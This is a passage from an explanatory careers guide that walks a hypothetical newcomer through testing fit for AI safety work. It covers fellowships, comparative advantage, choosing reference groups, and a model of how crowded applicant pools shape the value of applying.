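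A replication can't show whether she would choose good questions, because someone else chose the question. If an AI assistant writes the code, the replication tests her judgement of the results more than her programming. The ability to choose good questions matters when programmes select people. In 2026, MATS assessed applicants to its empirical track on research taste as well as technical skill, and the assessment included a coding test of three to five hours.

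Other areas need a different weekend project. For governance research, Hanna could take one clause of a draft law and write two pages on what a regulator would need to enforce it. Someone considering theory could try to prove a known result before looking at the published proof.

**A short project with feedback** takes one to four weeks, and this time she chooses the question. She might build a small evaluation, send it to two researchers, and revise it after they reply. The revision matters most, because it shows how quickly she improves when someone points out a fault. Without outside comments, she wouldn't know whether the result was any good. 80,000 Hours also quotes an Anthropic hiring manager who would immediately interview anyone able to fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. That standard is demanding for a programmer and irrelevant to governance.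 A project of this length can't show whether her interest would survive a year, or how she would do with better guidance.

**A part-time mentored project** adds regular contact with someone who knows the area. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a three-month remote programme that takes 5 to 20 hours a week, or about 65 to 260 hours in total. In the spring 2026 round, SPAR offered more than 130 projects and required no research experience. Most projects lead to a paper or preprint that participants co-author, and the programme ends with a day of presentations to safety organisations. SPAR wasn't paying participants in 2025.

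Hanna could do a SPAR project while earning money elsewhere. She would learn whether she can make steady progress on a question that takes months, and her mentor would see enough of her work to compare her with earlier participants. But the mentor usually defines the project, so it would test her more as a research contributor than as a lead. If she worked only five hours a week, slow progress might only mean that she had too little time.

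**A full-time fellowship** is the first test that resembles the job in both hours and setting, and it is paid. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a safety fellowship in collaboration with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation's own programme, the *Astra Fellowship*, accepts people without experience in AI safety.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2027 | 1 June to 20 August | $19,200, with free housing and food | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security |
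| Constellation's Astra, January 2026 cohort | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Over 80% of the first cohort have full-time AI safety jobs |
| Anthropic's fellowship, cohorts starting May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers |

Fellows also get money for computing. MATS provides $24,000 in total, while Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month, as does Constellation for empirical researchers. Dates change from round to round. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a cohort running from September 2026 to February 2027. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a careers office notice, gives January 2027 as the expected start of Anthropic's next cohort. Applicants need strong Python skills but no doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience.

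Fellows can produce substantial research. One group at Anthropic studied how a model with a preference for owls can pass it on through sequences of numbers it generates. A second model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls, provided that both started from the same base model.

The results in the table are better evidence about the programmes than about any one fellow. The programmes pick promising people, some of whom would have found a safety job anyway. And if more than 80% of fellows produce a paper, a fellow can't learn much from producing one about how they compare with the rest. It is better evidence if a mentor wants to keep working with them. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, but more than 80% of those who apply get one, so getting an extension doesn't distinguish a fellow much either. Hanna would learn more by asking which parts of the project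 her mentor would trust her to do alone.

Fellowships also take a long time to start. For the winter 2027 round, MATS closed applications on 6 September 2026 for a start on 19 January, four and a half months later. Hanna has savings for six months, so she would have to apply while still running the smaller tests. The first application takes a few hours and can cover several tracks. She would learn little from a rejection, partly because there are few places, and MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times before.

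**A job** is the longest test, and a year or two in one shows whether a person keeps improving after the novelty wears off. 80,000 Hours thinks the best trial for many people considering technical research is a machine learning engineering job outside safety. Such a job tests engineering skill well, but it can't show whether someone can find a useful safety question.

How well someone does in a job also depends on their team, so it is hard to tell how much of their success is their own. The 80,000 Hours guide describes a study of star investment analysts whose rankings tended to fall after another firm hired them away, which suggests that their old colleagues had contributed to their success. Employers misjudge fit too, even after interviews and references. One headhunting firm found that about 40% of the senior people it had placed were gone within 18 months.

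### If skills can be learned

If people can learn most skills, how well a newcomer does in the first month may be a weak guide to where they fit. 80,000 Hours argues that people build their abilities more than they discover them, and that they should ask what they could become good at. Its career review adds that enjoyment can follow expertise. Sackett and colleagues consider the skills behind work samples and knowledge tests easier to improve through practice than general ability or personality.

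This is a good reason to ignore small differences at the start. Hanna's first policy memo will probably be better than her first evaluation, because she already writes well. A few weeks of practice could remove that advantage.

But people also learn at different speeds, and the same person may learn faster in one area than in another. Suppose Hanna's governance work starts at 50 points and improves by 2 a week, while her evaluations work starts at 30 and improves by 4. After four weeks governance leads by 58 to 46, but evaluations catches up in week 10 and leads by 110 to 90 in week 20. Anyone who compared only her work after a month would recommend the wrong area. 80,000 Hours advises people to look at how fast they improve compared with others of similar experience, because it thinks this probably predicts long-term success better than their current level.

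Improvement is harder to measure than current ability because Hanna has to subtract an early result from a later one, and both contain errors. If the errors are unrelated and equally large, the typical error in the difference is about 1.4 times as big as in a single result. The difference between two pieces of work done a week apart will mostly reflect chance, so she needs several pieces over a month or more, preferably judged by the same person.

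The evidence on whether practice eventually closes the gaps between people is mixed. The Olympiad results suggest that differences at 17 or 18 can last for decades, though some contestants had much better training than others, so the scores don't measure talent alone. The correlation of 0.07 between years of experience and performance also suggests that time in a job doesn't bring everyone to the same level. But most of those people had already learned the basics, so the correlation is weak evidence about someone's first few hundred hours.

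Staying power also differs. Someone who learns quickly for a month and then can't face another failed training run won't benefit much from having learned quickly. The short tests can't measure staying power directly, but they can reveal a strong dislike of the daily work. So a newcomer should give little weight to a weak start, more to slow progress after good feedback, and most to months of dreading the work.

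### Misleading failures

Failing a test of fit is weaker evidence than it feels. By the earlier calculation, someone who scores at the 10th percentile on a work sample still has a 33% chance of belonging in the top half. Three common causes of failure have little to do with the person.

A project may go badly because of the mentor rather than poor fit. Suppose Hanna thinks it equally likely that she is or isn't suited to evaluations. With an attentive mentor, a well-suited person does well in a three-month project 80% of the time and a badly suited one 30% of the time. If her project goes badly, the chance that she is well suited falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. With a mentor who rarely replies, the chances of doing well might be 40% and 20%. The same failure then lowers her estimate only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, so she has learned little. She would learn much more by repeating the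 project with an attentive mentor. If two projects went badly under attentive mentors, her estimate would fall to about 8%.

A badly chosen project can mislead her in the same way. She might look for deception in a model too weak to deceive anyone, or search for a pattern that doesn't exist. 80,000 Hours gives the example of two equally skilled researchers who choose equally promising questions, one of which turns out to be much easier. Hanna can ask her mentor whether a strong researcher would have got a result with the same time and computing power. If not, the useful evidence is how she worked, including how soon she noticed the problem and whether she checked the simplest explanation first.

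Many successful projects don't end in a paper either. MATS counts more than 215 publications from 631 alumni, about one for every three people, and some of these may have several alumni as authors. Three quarters of its earlier alumni work in the field, so finishing a fellowship without a paper can't be a reliable sign of poor fit.

Theory is the hardest area in which to test fit quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, people develop reliable intuitions where results arrive soon, they can practise often and conditions stay stable. In theoretical research, results rarely arrive soon and there are few chances to practise. Someone can spend three months on a promising idea and still not know whether it was a mistake. MATS gives standardised tests to applicants for its empirical track, but sends theory applicants straight to individual mentors, who set their own questions.

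A newcomer to theory can get feedback sooner by working on problems whose answers someone else already knows, or by asking a mentor to judge each step instead of the final result. According to 80,000 Hours, as of 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, looked for four qualities when hiring theorists: creativity on open problems, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and having thought a lot about alignment. An applicant can show all four without a finished discovery. These qualities suggest that the applicant might be good at theory, but they don't show whether the applicant could tolerate a year without a result.

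## Whom should newcomers compare themselves with: the median worker, the next candidate or the whole field?

Suppose Hanna has built a small evaluation and written a policy memo, and has a rough idea of how well she does each kind of work. To choose between them, she still has to compare herself with someone. Advisers use at least four different comparisons, often without saying which one they mean.

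A newcomer can compare her own skills with each other, which is mostly what Ngo asks of people who choose by fit. She can also compare herself with the median worker (the middle person when a field is ranked by output), the next-best candidate for the place, or everyone who could fill the same set of roles. Only the last comparison shows her comparative advantage, which is the role she should take when a group divides roles to get the most done in total, even if she isn't very good at it.

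### Two people and two places

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, a set of research notes from 2018, explains this with two invented people. Carlie and Dave can each work in research or in outreach, and would produce these amounts of impact:

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both, they should both go there, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11. But suppose each role has only one place, and a second person in the same role would add nothing. With Dave in research and Carlie in outreach, they produce 1 + 7 = 8. If they swap, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, although he is worse at it than Carlie and would produce four times as much in outreach. Carlie would produce 5 fewer units in research than in outreach, while Dave produces only 3 fewer.

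Dave could easily choose outreach by mistake. It is the better of his two skills, by 4 to 1, and his personal fit is also better there, since he is 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach and 50% in research. Comparing himself with the next-best candidate gives the right answer, research, because he would produce 3 units less than Carlie in outreach but only 1 less in research. But this works only because Carlie is next in line for both places and would take whichever one he left. In a real field, the next in line for each place are usually different people, and Dave wouldn't know where each would go if he took the place.

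80,000 Hours used this kind of reasoning in its early days, when Benjamin Todd and someone called Matt were deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money elsewhere to donate. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so they concluded that Todd should run it. Their case was easier than Carlie and Dave's, because neither Todd nor Matt was better at both.

### When differences matter and when ratios do

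Economists usually teach comparative advantage with ratios, and for Carlie and Dave ratios give the opposite answer.

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the economist David Ricardo imagined that a certain amount of cloth takes 100 men a year to make in England and 90 in Portugal, while a certain amount of wine takes 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal is better at both, but wine takes 1.2 times as much labour as cloth in England and only 0.89 times as much in Portugal. The two countries need 390 men in total if each makes both goods for itself, but only 360 if England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine.

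Ricardo applied the same test to individuals in a footnote. In his example, one man is 20% better than another at making hats and 33% better at making shoes, so he should make only shoes and leave the hats to the other. Carlie is 100% better than Dave at research and 75% better at outreach, so by this test she should do the research and he should do the outreach. She gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research, while Dave gives up 4. Yet this arrangement produces 6 units in total, and they would produce 8 if they swapped roles.

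Ricardo's test goes wrong because it assumes that people can divide their time. Suppose the group needs exactly one unit of research and can use any amount of outreach. Carlie could do the research in half her time and produce 3.5 units of outreach in the other half, which makes 7.5 with Dave's 4. If Dave did the research instead, it would take all his time and leave only Carlie's 7 units of outreach. So if they can split their time, Carlie should do the research, as the test implies. But if each role needs one full-time person, she can't switch to outreach after finishing the research Dave would have done.

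Ratios also work for money, which is easy to divide. In another 80,000 Hours example, there are 30 people like Carlie, who can each produce 3 units of direct work or donate $4, and 30 like Dave, who can each produce 1 unit or donate $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn money, their $60 pays for all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn money instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all the Daves, who together produce only 60 units. Comparing ratios gives the better arrangement, with Carlies doing direct work and Daves earning, because a Carlie produces 0.75 units for each dollar she could have donated and a Dave only 0.5.

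Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, sets out the general rule for one worker per place, a problem that the economists Koopmans and Beckmann analysed in 1957. If a₁₂ is what worker 1 produces in place 2, and so on, worker 1 should take place 1 and worker 2 should take place 2 when

a₁₁ + a₂₂ > a₁₂ + a₂₁

which is the same as

a₁₁ − a₁₂ > a₂₁ − a₂₂

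The rule compares differences, so ratios can mislead. In one of Heckman's examples, the first worker produces 1 in one place or 9 in the other, and the second produces 2 or 11. The first worker should take the place where they produce 1, since 1 + 11 is more than 9 + 2, although the ratios (9 to 1 against 11 to 2) favour the opposite. Heckman concludes that opportunity cost settles who goes where, rather than absolute or comparative advantage. Opportunity cost here means what the group gives up by putting someone in one place instead of another.

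Heckman uses the term "comparative advantage" only for the ratio, but Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Comparative and Absolute Advantage* (2016) defines it by lost output. Suppose worker A can produce 9 units in one job or 6 in another, and worker B can produce 8 or 4. Moving to the second job reduces A's output by 3 units and B's by 4, so A should take it. The ratios give the same answer here, so a student could work through the example without noticing that there are two definitions. 80,000 Hours uses the term to mean whichever role leads to the highest total, so a newcomer who has learned the textbook version from trade can easily misapply it to jobs.

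The answer also depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If outreach is useless without research to talk about, and research is useless if nobody hears of it, the group's impact might be the product of the two outputs. Dave in research gives 1 × 7 = 7, while Dave in outreach gives 2 × 4 = 8, so now he should do outreach. 80,000 Hours also multiplies the outputs in its appendix, but changes Dave's outreach figure from 4 to 3. That lowers the second product to 6, so Dave seems to belong in research however the outputs combine, which isn't true with the original figure.

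Multiplying research by outreach matters most when two people do much of the work. Suppose instead that a field already has 100 units of each, and one new place in each. Putting Dave in research and Hanna in outreach gives 101 × 107 = 10,807, while swapping them gives 104 × 102 = 10,608. Comparing differences again picks the better assignment, because neither newcomer changes the totals much. So two founders whose work is worthless without each other's should compare ratios, but Hanna is joining a field with many people in each area and should compare differences.

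### What prices would do

Every arrangement of two people is easy to check, but ten people can fill ten places in 3,628,800 ways. Nobody knows how productive each person would be in each place, either.

A market can solve this problem without anyone calculating the total for every possible arrangement. Suppose Carlie and Dave had to pay 4 units for the outreach place, while the research place was free. Carlie would keep 7 − 4 = 3 units in outreach, more than the 2 she would get in research. Dave would keep nothing in outreach, so he would choose research. Any price between 3 and 5 would lead them both to the right role, and neither would need to know anything about the other. Heckman's notes prove that such prices always exist when each place takes one worker.

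johnswentworth, in *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, gives a similar rule for any number of goods, provided that people can divide them finely. People should multiply what they could produce of each good by what one more unit is worth to the whole system, then choose the largest result. For example, apples are worth 1, oranges 2 and bananas 3. Someone who could produce one apple, one orange or a quarter of a banana should produce the orange, because the three options are worth 1, 2 and 0.75. A reader replied that "find your comparative advantage" is very weak advice when there are more than two goods. That seems right if people only know how they compare with others. They also need to know what the system is short of.

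Wages could show newcomers where they are most needed, but 80,000 Hours noted in 2018 that pay in this kind of work doesn't match its social value, and it still doesn't. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an 80,000 Hours career profile on training people and building organisations for the field, describes some of the most promising roles there as hard to fill, yet puts their median pay below that of technical roles. Newcomers who chose by pay would therefore pass over the roles that most need filling.

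Without useful prices, the best substitute is to ask people who see many candidates. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a hiring manager how much impact the newcomer would have in the role, how much the other candidates would have, and what those candidates would do otherwise. The manager can also say how large a yearly donation would be as useful as the newcomer's work. Managers may not want to answer questions about other applicants, and Hanna could hardly ask before applying. But if she applies for two kinds of role, the people assessing her can make much of the comparison for her.

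### Does AI safety meet the conditions?

Hanna's comparative advantage will often be the role in which she would have the most impact without taking anyone else into account, which 80,000 Hours calls her single-player advantage. According to the notes, the two are likely to differ when three conditions all hold: the roles have diminishing returns or complement each other, people respond to each other's choices, and the skills people have don't match the skills the group needs.

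Returns diminish when each extra worker adds less than the one before. A research group might need one economist, one biologist and one psychologist, but gain much less from a second economist. Roles are complementary when each makes the other more valuable, as with people who organise events and people who advertise them.

AI safety clearly has complementary roles. Junior researchers need mentors, and an evaluation is more useful if somebody in government can act on the result. According to the fieldbuilding profile, one hour of good fieldbuilding can enable many hours of direct work. Diminishing returns are easy to see within a team of five, which may need only one person to run its computers. But 80,000 Hours wasn't sure that they matter much in a large population, where one more person hardly changes the value of the next. Whether Hanna becomes the thirtieth or the thirty-first person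 working on some kind of evaluation probably matters little. So the condition holds better for choosing between roles, or between places on a small team, than for choosing between whole research areas.

If Dave already has the outreach place and will keep it whatever Carlie does, she would add nothing in outreach, so she should do research and produce 2. Her comparative advantage depends on whether Dave is willing to move.

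It is possible to work out how willing he has to be. If Carlie prepares for outreach and Dave makes room by moving to research, they produce 8 in total. If he doesn't move, they produce only his 4. If she goes into research from the start, they produce 6 for certain. Preparing for outreach is better when

8p + 4(1 − p) > 6

where p is the chance that Dave will move. So p has to be more than 50%.

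People adjust to each other's choices only if they know what the field needs, care about it and roughly agree on it. AI safety does fairly well on information. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), for example, Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about their hiring needs and passed the answers on to job hunters. Agreement is much rarer. Someone who thinks interpretability is the only approach that could work won't move to governance just because a stranger has joined the interpretability team. Many newcomers also choose by enjoyment, as Ngo advises. Few of them know who else is choosing, and AI safety meets this condition least well, except inside a single organisation or fellowship, where the same few people assign everyone.

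If half of a group's jobs are in research and half in operations, but 70% of its members are best suited to research, some of them should do operations instead. Those who would lose least by switching should be the ones to move. Even two people with identical skills can face this problem. If Carlie and Dave both produced 2 in research and 7 in outreach, one of them would still have to do research, though it wouldn't matter which.

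AI safety seems to have such a mismatch. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which draws on about three years of documents about hiring, reports a strong supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. It also reports a weaker supply of people for policy and governance, though it found little information about what those areas need.

However, a shortage doesn't give a newcomer a comparative advantage in filling it. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers had most trouble finding people who could own and lead work independently. Hanna can't do that yet in any area. The mismatch is mainly a reason for her to look harder at governance, where an able beginner who understands evaluations may be rarer.

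### Relative fit

To bring all this into its career framework, 80,000 Hours added a factor called relative fit, meaning how good someone would be at a role compared with other members of the community. Its formula, which it called very rough, was

long-term impact = (career capital potential + role impact potential) × (personal fit + relative fit)

Personal fit stays in the formula partly because the community doesn't respond perfectly, and partly because people who do well in a role gain more career capital and are more likely to stay. A person who shares only some of the community's aims also has less reason to fill its gaps.

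The formula fails for Carlie and Dave. Each can be compared only with the other, so for both of them relative fit is the same as personal fit. Dave's personal fit is 50% in research and 57% in outreach, and a typical person also has more impact in outreach. If career capital is equal in both roles, the formula favors outreach for Dave, and the pair either end up with 6 units instead of 8 or compete for one place.

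The formula fails because relative fit compares people within one role. Comparative advantage also depends on how well each person would do in the other role and on how many places there are, and the formula includes neither. Adding the two kinds of fit also counts the same strength twice when the community and the people likely to take the job are nearly the same group, as they often are in AI safety.

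80,000 Hours acknowledged its uncertainty and published the notes to get feedback. The formula for a good career in its current guide includes personal fit but not relative fit. The older advice to rank roles by single-player advantage first, then adjust the ranking only as far as there is good evidence about the other people available, has held up better. For Hanna, that means estimating what she would accomplish in evaluations and governance, weighting each estimate by the value of the area, and moving a role up if she learns that few others could fill it.

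### The median worker

Most newcomers will probably compare themselves with the median worker because that is the easiest comparison. They need to know only where they would rank in one field, not what everyone else could do in every role. An edge over the median is an absolute advantage, which means producing more than someone else in the same role, although the Timaeus researcher calls it a comparative advantage.

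Comparing oneself with peers helps predict success, because someone who does well against them is more likely to get good references, interesting offers and a manager's confidence. A newcomer can also estimate their rank from their track record. In an example from the current 80,000 Hours guide, a graduate student is in the top quarter of the class, and about half the graduate students in the subject go on to academic careers. If those are the better half, the student will be roughly in the middle of academia. According to an older 80,000 Hours article, the student's true prospects are a little worse, because some of their good record was probably luck.

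One problem with using the median worker is that, in a heavy-tailed field, a few very productive people pull the average above the median. In Daniel and Todd's figures, quoted earlier, a scientist at the 90th percentile has 3.1 times the median number of citations. If citations follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 1.5 times the median. So a newcomer who gets 1.5 times as much done as the median researcher may only be average.

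The product model needs a comparison with the average, so someone who uses the median instead, and enters 1.5 where the right figure is 1, will overstate their impact by 50%. The error would be smaller among cooks, whose output varies much less. Their average is close to the median, and a cook producing 1.5 times the median would be in the top tenth.

A bigger problem is that taking a job rarely displaces the median worker. Suppose a newcomer could fill a place in either interpretability or governance research. The figures are illustrative multiples of the median worker's output in each area.

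| | Interpretability | Governance research |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Best rejected candidate | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gain from hiring the newcomer | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Compared with the median worker, the newcomer looks better suited to interpretability. But the interpretability team would do almost as well without them, while the governance team would lose a lot. If the median worker does equally valuable work in both areas, the newcomer should choose governance. Interpretability would be the better choice only if its median worker did more than five times as much good as the median governance researcher.

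Adding up both places gives the same result. The total is 1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6 with the newcomer in governance and the other candidate in interpretability, and 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2 if they swap. The difference of 0.4 equals the gap between the two gains.

Even this comparison can go wrong, because the table includes only people who applied for each place. Suppose the person who narrowly missed the interpretability job had never considered governance, but would try it after being rejected and would produce 1.3 there. If the newcomer takes the interpretability place, the total is now 1.5 + 1.3 = 2.8, which is more than 2.6. The newcomer should then choose interpretability after all, because that sends someone even better to governance. Comparing oneself with the next-best candidate therefore can't fully replace comparing everyone who could fill the two roles.

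The gains are also harder to estimate than the newcomer's output. The 0.1 gain is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so if the rejected candidate would produce 1.3 instead of 1.4, the gain doubles. The newcomer will rarely have met that candidate, and selection tests are not accurate enough for even the employer to be sure who is better. Only a large gap, like the one in governance, is likely to remain if the estimates improve.

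The median worker is a safer comparison in two situations. In the first, the runner-up would be about equally good in both areas. If both rejected candidates produced 1.0, the newcomer would add 0.5 in interpretability and 0.2 in governance, which ranks the areas in the same order as the newcomer's own output of 1.5 and 1.2. In the second, nobody loses a place, for example because a researcher starts a project independently or an organisation hires everyone who is good enough. The newcomer then adds the full 1.5 or 1.2. But these figures are multiples of the median worker's output in each area, and that output may be worth more or less in interpretability than in governance.

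### The wrong reference group

Hanna has compared her writing with that of other programmers, who rarely write, and her programming with the code that interpretability researchers publish. These comparisons seem to favour governance only because she used a different group for each.

She should compare both skills with those of the people in each area. Among people applying to governance roles, her writing might be average and her programming skill rare. Her advantage in governance would then be her programming, so she should look for governance work that uses it, such as designing ways to check what a data centre is computing. If she applied to draft policy memos instead, she would be competing on a skill that nearly all the other applicants have.

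Newcomers can also compare themselves with too wide a group. 80,000 Hours often met people who compared themselves with the general public and concluded that they should do research because they were analytical, or earn money to donate because they could earn a lot. But many others in the effective altruism community were analytical too, and some of those already doing direct work could have donated more than $500,000 a year. A strength that nearly everyone in the community shares doesn't give someone a reason to choose one role over another.

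People make the opposite mistake when they compare themselves only with their friends. Suppose Hanna is better at building evaluations than 90% of applicants, while each of her four closest friends in the field is better than 95%. She would be the weakest of the five and might wrongly conclude that evaluations aren't for her. Friends are often good at the same things, so each of them seems least special at the skill that brought them together.

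Fellowships can have the same effect. If a programme ranked its applicants perfectly and accepted the best 5%, the weakest fellow would be better than 95% of the people who applied, and the median fellow better than 97.5%. Real selection is much less accurate, but fellows still see only the people who got in, so being below average among them is weak evidence against staying in the area. 80,000 Hours recommends using surveys of the community's skills instead of impressions. In 2018 it had no such survey, so it suggested asking well-connected people which skills were rare.

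The right comparison group can also change while someone is training. 80,000 Hours expected a growing community to become more like the general population, which would make skills that are rare everywhere a safer investment than skills that are scarce only in the community. In 2018 it gave operations as its example of a shortage, and warned that an influx of people good at operations would make learning those skills less valuable. If Hanna spent two years preparing for governance work because few people in AI safety can both read a technical paper and draft a regulation, she would be competing with everyone who had followed the same advice.

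## How much does a newcomer add when many others want the same place?

Hanna would have plenty of competition. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of the MATS fellowship, and about 120 of them, or roughly one in 18, got an offer, according to MATS's (2026) analysis of its own selection process. Another 63 or so went on a waiting list. Even among the 1,059 people who reached the final stage, only about one in nine received an offer, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*.

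Other programmes seem at least as hard to enter. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, found more than 20 full-time fellowships and put the acceptance rate of the research fellowships below 5%. Only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. Clay also says that fellowships receive more applications a year than there are people working in AI safety. The number of applications overstates the number of rivals, because one person may send ten, but it does show how many people a newcomer might compete with in any one round.

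Nobody collects comparable figures for junior jobs, but a newcomer can ask an employer how many people applied for the last opening.

### How crowded is each area?

Hanna would most like to know the number of applicants per place in interpretability, evaluations and governance, but the available counts cover only places. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collected the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. Garg had spent months applying for short research posts in AI safety, mostly without success, and wanted to see where senior people were backing new researchers. One theme was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer how a model computes its answers.

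A count like this can mislead someone who is choosing an area. Suppose interpretability has 60 projects and 1,800 applicants, while governance has 20 projects and 300 applicants. Interpretability has three times as many projects but twice as many applicants per project. Projects also differ in size, and one mentor may take four people while another takes only one. Mentors offer projects that interest them, which may not match what employers will pay for a year later.

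Headcounts would help only a little in judging how crowded each area is. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes an attempt in spring 2026, made for MATS, to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. But many organisations work on several areas at once, so even a complete list would leave a lot of guesswork about the size of each area. MATS has thirty-odd empirical streams and six for theory, which gives a rough idea of how the areas compare in size.

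Mentors in different areas also look for different skills. In MATS's analysis, interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors in control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills, which counted slightly against applicants for work on evaluating capabilities. Hanna, who writes clean code and good prose, might rank near the top of the applicants for a control project and far lower for an interpretability project, even if both had the same number of applicants.

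### The applicant's gamble

Competition for a place can reduce a newcomer's chance of getting in and, separately, their impact. Dan MacKinlay's 2025 model of career changes into AI safety covers both effects. The first of its three steps involves only the applicant.

MacKinlay's example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to effective charities. She has saved enough to spend six months without pay looking for a job in AI safety. If she finds nothing, the attempt costs her $25,000. The chance of success at which she breaks even is

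break-even chance per application = cost of one more application / value of getting the job

The value of the job includes any change in salary and, as far as Alice cares about it, the job's impact. Suppose, for illustration, that she values the job at $200,000 and can make 12 applications in the six months, so that each costs about $2,080. She breaks even if each application has about a 1% chance of success, which gives her only about a 12% chance of finding a job if the applications are independent. So it can be rational for Alice to attempt a move that will probably fail, and people who advise her to try aren't necessarily giving bad advice.

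Alice's real chance is probably lower than this suggests. MacKinlay points out that applications aren't independent, because the next employer is likely to share the last one's reasons for rejecting her.

### What the field gains from a larger pool

In the second step, MacKinlay asks how many people like Alice the field should want. More applicants give employers a better choice. But if the number of places is fixed, each extra applicant also leaves one more person without a place, and that person may have given up useful work or stopped donating in order to try. The model excludes Alice's lost salary because it includes only public gains and losses.

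In the simplest case, N people, including the newcomer, apply for K places. Employers can see exactly how good each applicant is and take the best K. Quality follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so most applicants are fairly ordinary, and the number above a given level falls by the same proportion with each equal step up in quality.

Before anyone knows who is good, each applicant has the same chance of being among the best K, namely K/N. To get in, the newcomer has to beat the weakest person who would otherwise have had a place. In an exponential distribution, the people who beat any given level beat it by m on average, however high the level is. So the newcomer's expected contribution is

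(K/N) × m = Km/N

If 1,000 people apply for 10 places and the average applicant is worth 1 unit, one more applicant has a 1% chance of getting in and adds 0.01 units in expectation. If filling a place with an average applicant does $100,000 worth of good, that expected contribution is worth $1,000. If each failed attempt also costs the public $2,000, the best number of applicants for the field is 500, where the expected value of one more applicant (Km/N) equals the cost of a failure. The other 500 would then do more harm than good by applying.

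The best pool size changes a lot if quality is heavy-tailed. If average quality and costs stay the same, but quality follows a Pareto distribution in which the share of people above a given level falls to a quarter each time the level doubles, the best pool is about 6,100 people. The pool is this large because finding the few exceptional people is worth having many others fail.

### What success adds

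In the third step, MacKinlay supposes that Alice counts only her counterfactual impact, the difference between what she would achieve and what the person she displaces would have achieved.

In the exponential case this difference doesn't depend on the size of the pool. Dividing her expected contribution by her chance of success gives

(Km/N) / (K/N) = m

With 10 places and 1,000 applicants, the average person hired does work worth about 5.6 units. The next in line would have done work worth about 4.6, so hiring the first person instead adds 1 unit. With 10,000 applicants, the figures rise to 7.9 and 6.9, and the gain is still 1. A successful applicant who claimed credit for all the work done in the job would overstate their contribution by a factor of five to eight.

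When applicants' worth follows a heavy-tailed distribution, the gain from success grows with the number of applicants. The table uses the same Pareto distribution as before and gives all gains as multiples of an average applicant's worth.

| Applicants for 10 places | Chance of a place | Gain if successful, exponential | Gain if successful, heavy-tailed | Expected gain from applying, exponential | Expected gain from applying, heavy-tailed |
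|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 4.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 15.6 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

In the heavy-tailed case, someone who wins one of 10 places against 10,000 people is probably exceptional, and the person they displace is probably much less so. But the expected gain from applying still falls as the pool grows, because the chance of winning a place falls faster than the gain from winning one rises.

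Research output looks heavy-tailed, as the counts of papers and citations showed earlier, but much of that spread comes from luck that employers couldn't have foreseen. This calculation depends on how much applicants vary in the quality that employers can see when they choose. Nobody has measured that variation for AI safety applicants, and MacKinlay doesn't claim to know which column of the table applies.

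### Too many applicants?

MacKinlay also compared the applicant pool that would be best for the field with the pool that would form if people kept applying for as long as it was worthwhile for them. In one heavy-tailed version of the model, the best pool had about 11,600 applicants, while individual choices produced a pool of more than 178,000, about 15 times as large. For the field's benefit, people should stop joining once the expected benefit of one more applicant drops below $18,000. Alice keeps applying long after that point because another attempt costs her only $690 in the model.

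These figures are illustrative and don't forecast how many people will apply. Several assumptions widen the gap between the two pools. The tail has to be heavy enough to make a very unlikely success worth pursuing. The number of places is also fixed, employers rank everyone perfectly, and applicants know nothing about their own quality.

The $690 also depends on Alice having many separate chances each year. That fits badly with the second step, where each applicant has one fixed quality that every employer can see. If ten applications to similar employers amount to one real chance, an attempt costs her $6,900 and she gives up much sooner. So the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Programmes that encourage people to apply don't pay for failed applications, and they have little reason to find out whether there are too many.

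MacKinlay concluded that someone in Alice's position should usually keep the job and donate, unless she has strong evidence both that talent is very heavy-tailed and that she is in the tail. She could look for that evidence by applying for a few roles before resigning, or by asking a funder for a career transition grant and taking a refusal seriously.

The problem is milder for people early in their careers because they have less to lose. Hanna has no senior salary to give up and isn't donating, so a failed attempt would cost the public almost nothing. She would lose some savings and a few months of junior pay but keep whatever she had learned. If the cost of failure is $200 instead of $2,000, the best pool size in the exponential example rises from 500 to 5,000. The model doesn't apply to people who start a new organisation, since they aren't competing for an existing place.

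### Where the displaced candidate goes

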